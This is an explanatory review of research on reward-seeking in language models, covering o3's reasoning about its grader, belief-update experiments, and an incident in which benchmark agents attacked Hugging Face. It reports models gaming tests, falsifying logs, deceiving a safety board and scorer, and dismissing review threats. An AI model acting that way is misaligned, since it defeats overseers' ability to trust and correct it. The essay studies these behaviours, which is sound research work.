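Turner has withdrawn his 2022 argument that reward-seeking was unlikely to become an agent's main goal because the agent would form other goals before it knew what reward was. A language model already understands the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did, but still predicts that it won't arise spontaneously.

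Some critics reply that his original argument covers only a narrow and largely outdated class of agents, and that language models hack because they optimize reward. An intermediate view is that models such as OpenAI's o3 try to complete the task, but their version of the task is closer to what training rewarded than to what the user meant, so tampering with test code can count as completing it. On this view, a model might trade passing tests against writing readable code at a steady rate without having a high score as a goal.

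### Reasoning about the grader

In 2026 OpenAI examined o3's written reasoning at successive *checkpoints* (saved versions of the model) during a stretch of reinforcement learning before any safety training. It used the term *metagaming* for reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario the model is given. Metagaming, as measured by an automated monitor, increased on both alignment tests and difficult engineering tasks. On the alignment tests, the share of responses that mentioned being in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stretch of training included no alignment environments. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the whole increase, because metagaming also rose in a test where reasoning length stayed roughly constant.

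The model's actions did not change along with its reasoning. In one test, where the model could give a safety board false copies of its survey answers, oversight and reward came up more and more in its reasoning, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it started. OpenAI concluded that the model's written reasoning did not directly show why it took a misaligned action.

In another test, on falsifying logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% of responses at the late checkpoint to 2.7% in the released version of o3, and misbehavior fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for better reasons, or it may have stopped writing about its grader. OpenAI was still trying to distinguish the two explanations.

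*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* uses a prompt that directly asks for one type of number, odd or even, but includes a hint that the other type will earn reward. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early one or the released o3. It did so even when the hint was in Brainfuck, a notoriously hard-to-read programming language. The model followed the hint less often, but still sometimes, when told that doing so would be misaligned or that humans would review its reasoning if it did. In some cases, it decided that the threat of review was a bluff.

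Simple confusion about the instruction does not easily explain these results, but the model may still have taken the hint as a sign of what the developers really wanted. *Metagaming matters for training evaluation and oversight* describes similar behavior in alignment tests, where the model often found an interpretation under which its developers intended the misaligned action. A model that reasons this way might be pursuing reward and making excuses, or trying to do what its developers want and misjudging what that is.

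### Changing what a model believes

A more direct test is to change a model's beliefs about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), at OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader prefers.

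Researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and blog posts. In the first copy's documents, the grader prefers programs that build lists with a compact expression called a list comprehension, while users prefer ordinary loops. The second copy's documents reverse these preferences. If the model follows its grader, the first copy should write more comprehensions than the second. The documents describe only these preferences, never how a model behaves, so neither copy has an example to imitate.

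The researchers gave users the opposite preference because an earlier version of the method, which described only one party's preference, had failed. In that version, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured comprehensions, inferred that the leadership must want to follow the law, and wrote comprehensions.

The experimenters conveyed the preference through documents instead of stating it in the prompt, because a model might recognize the prompt as a test. In one transcript, a model concluded that it should side with users because graders would reward that. An experimenter who saw only the answer would have counted the model as loyal to users.

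### Models with a planted goal

To check the method on models whose goals they already knew, Højmark and colleagues made three models from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. One was meant to please the grader, one users and one OpenAI's leadership. For each, they first instructed the model to act for the chosen party in a workspace full of conflicting preferences, and kept the runs in which it did. They then had the model rewrite its reasoning so that pleasing this party appeared to be its own goal, and trained it on the result.

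On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for all three models. For example, reversing the preferences of the grader and users changed the rate of comprehensions by 81 percentage points in the model trained to please graders. But on the other three types of task, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. It still favoured users more than the original gpt-oss-120b did, so the method is more reliable for detecting a change in a model than for determining which party it favours.

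*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) had used invented documents in a similar way. According to Højmark and colleagues, the earlier study gave models beliefs about what reward models prefer, and the models generalized to behave accordingly.

Such experiments show that a network can represent a grader's preferences and apply them to new cases. The models trained to please one party also acted on preferences they learned about only afterwards, which a fixed list of habits would not allow. But the researchers deliberately gave the models these beliefs or goals, so the experiments don't show that ordinary training on a weighted reward would produce them. Højmark and colleagues also caution that their small amount of training probably instilled surface patterns rather than deep preferences.

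### The effect of ordinary training

The o3 checkpoints come closer to answering that question, because nobody had set out to make the model please its grader. Højmark and colleagues gave an early and a late checkpoint opposite beliefs about whether the grader rewarded honesty or completing the task. In each case, the model also believed that OpenAI's leadership preferred the other. Each model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could complete the task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often each model broke it. The last column gives the difference in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which gives more weight to differences near 0% or 100%.

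| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as it did after reading documents that said the grader rewarded completing the task. Documents that said the opposite changed how often it did so. This suggests that the model's default behaviour matched a belief that graders reward finished work. The test on falsifying logs gave similar results.

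The researchers also tested four checkpoints on three harmless matters of programming style, across 14 sets of tasks. On average, later checkpoints sided more strongly with the grader. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and the leadership, the differences changed comparatively little, so it is unlikely that later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing documents. The increase was clear on some tasks and weak or uncertain on others, and all the checkpoints come from a single training run.

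Højmark and colleagues also studied two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had trained with a reward for passing tests. Both had learned to cheat by editing the test files. In gpt-oss-120b, this training raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. In Kimi K2.5, a model from another developer, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the models had learned something broader than how to cheat in that way.

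Models also seem to differ in what they learn from hacking. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that gpt-oss models fine-tuned to hack some coding problems hacked others much more readily than Qwen 3 models did.

The o3 and Redwood results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's behaviour depend more on what it believes its grader wants. They don't show that the model values reward for its own sake, since Højmark and colleagues' definition also covers a model that pleases its grader to protect some other goal. Fine-tuning on documents may also change a model in ways the researchers did not intend. Their tasks were mostly short programming tasks, so the models may behave differently in long projects or ordinary conversation.

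These experiments also show only which party's preference wins, not how much of one reward a model would give up for another. To measure this, an experimenter could write documents that state the grader's weights, for example a brevity bonus of 0.25 in one copy's documents and 0.5 in the other's, and test both copies on problems where those two values favor different answers.

### Reflexes, pursuit and the Hugging Face attack

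*Models may behave differently in graded episodes* (2026) distinguishes *reward-instilled reflexes*, habits that training rewarded, from *flexible reward-pursuit*, which adapts to whatever brings reward in a new situation. The paper argues that many everyday faults of language models are reflexes. For example, a Claude model may keep overstating its success even after a user has made clear that this is unwelcome and the model has agreed, whereas a model trying to satisfy that user would stop.

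That the fault persists is strong evidence that the model does not have the goal of satisfying this particular user. It is weaker evidence against the goal of satisfying the grader, because a user's complaint gives the model little information about what a grader would reward. In a reply to the post, a researcher who worked on both the metagaming study and the belief experiments cited the belief experiments as evidence that models adapt to what they think the grader will reward. The post's author had already accepted this, so the remaining disagreement is largely about how widely models do this outside tests and training.

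Even a model that flexibly pursues a goal may not be pursuing reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes AI systems that might instead want training to reinforce each of their actions, or want developers to deploy them. Any of these goals can lead to good scores in training, but the systems would behave differently if, for example, a low score made deployment more likely.

In a July 2026 incident outside a controlled experiment, agents acted on beliefs about a grader. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent breaks into software and retrieves data called a flag. Many of the agents found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior,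 reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed to attack mainly to find out how the benchmark's grader worked, rather than to steal answers.

The agents had already worked out how to generate the flags, but they thought the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, so they looked for ways to deceive it. As far as METR understands, OpenAI had not implemented that check, and the flags alone would have earned a pass. Because the agents were responding to a check they only believed existed, their behavior fits the explanation that they were pursuing a passing score better than the explanation that they were acting on reflex.

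Some agents also risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments to gather information for the group. This doesn't fit an agent that wants only its own score, although some of these agents believed they had already spoiled their chances of success.

This evidence about motives has several weaknesses. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. Their data missed a small part of the activity, and OpenAI could redact non-public information, though METR says it mentioned every important redaction. The investigators also had to infer motives from what the agents wrote and did, and they had no comparison group of agents with different beliefs about the scorer.

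### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

Another way to look for stable trade-offs is to ask a model to make many choices and fit a utility function to them. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this with 23 language models and 500 described outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer. Their statistical model gives each outcome x a utility with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and predicts that the language model will choose x over y with probability

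P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if the means differ by 1 and both variances are 1, the model should choose x 76% of the time.

The fit improved as models got larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. The largest models also named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time when asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum they would save from a fire.

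The researchers then estimated exchange rates by offering different quantities of various goods. They fitted a curve to each good X,

U(N) = a·ln(N) + b,

where N is the number of units. One result was that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Asked directly, it might deny having such a preference.

An exchange rate like this resembles a pair of reward weights only if the two goods have the same value of a. The rate is then the same at every quantity, and the choices match those of an agent that multiplies each quantity by a fixed weight. If instead one good has a = 1 and b = 2.3, and another has a = 1.5 and b = 0, one unit of the first is worth 4.6 units of the second, but 100 units of the first are worth only about 100 of the second. No fixed pair of weights explains these choices, even if the curves fit them perfectly.

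The wording of the questions can also affect the result. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question with the two options in both orders and combined the answers. If a model chooses x 90% of the time when it comes first and 30% when it comes second, the combined figure is 60%, a mild preference for x, even though the order affected the answers more than the content did. Larger models were more consistent when the presentation changed, so this is less of a concern for them.

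A consistent ranking is also weak evidence that the model pursues what it ranks highly, because a model that reproduced the typical priorities of its training text could be consistent too. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that shared training text is why the utilities of larger models resemble one another. They argue that the models do more than repeat biases in that text, citing answers to open questions and probes that predict utilities from the network's internal activations. But the open questions still test a model's stated choices, and a probe can detect a signal that the model doesn't use to choose.

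The belief experiments raise a further difficulty, because a model that tries to please its grader may answer a forced choice with the preference it expects the grader to approve of. The fitted utility would then describe the model's beliefs about its grader, and might change if those beliefs changed.

None of this connects the fitted trade-offs with reward weights. Mazeika and colleagues compare the utilities of different models with one another and with those of simulated politicians. GPT-4o's reward function is not public, and it may have had no component for lives in any country, so there is no training weight to compare with the ten-to-one rate. In the closest comparison, they trained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly and found that the change carried over to new scenarios. They knew the target, but it was a set of preferences rather than a weighted sum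 of rewards.

In the GRPO experiments that varied the weight on response length, researchers knew the weights but measured only length and accuracy. A researcher could also offer models trained at different length weights a choice between short and long responses with known chances of being correct, and find the gain in accuracy at which each model switches to the long response. A model that optimizes its training objective should switch when the gain in the probability of being correct equals its length weight. If the model internalized that weight, its switching point should also predict the length of its responses on new kinds of problem, and should not change when the model is given documents describing a change in the grader's weights.
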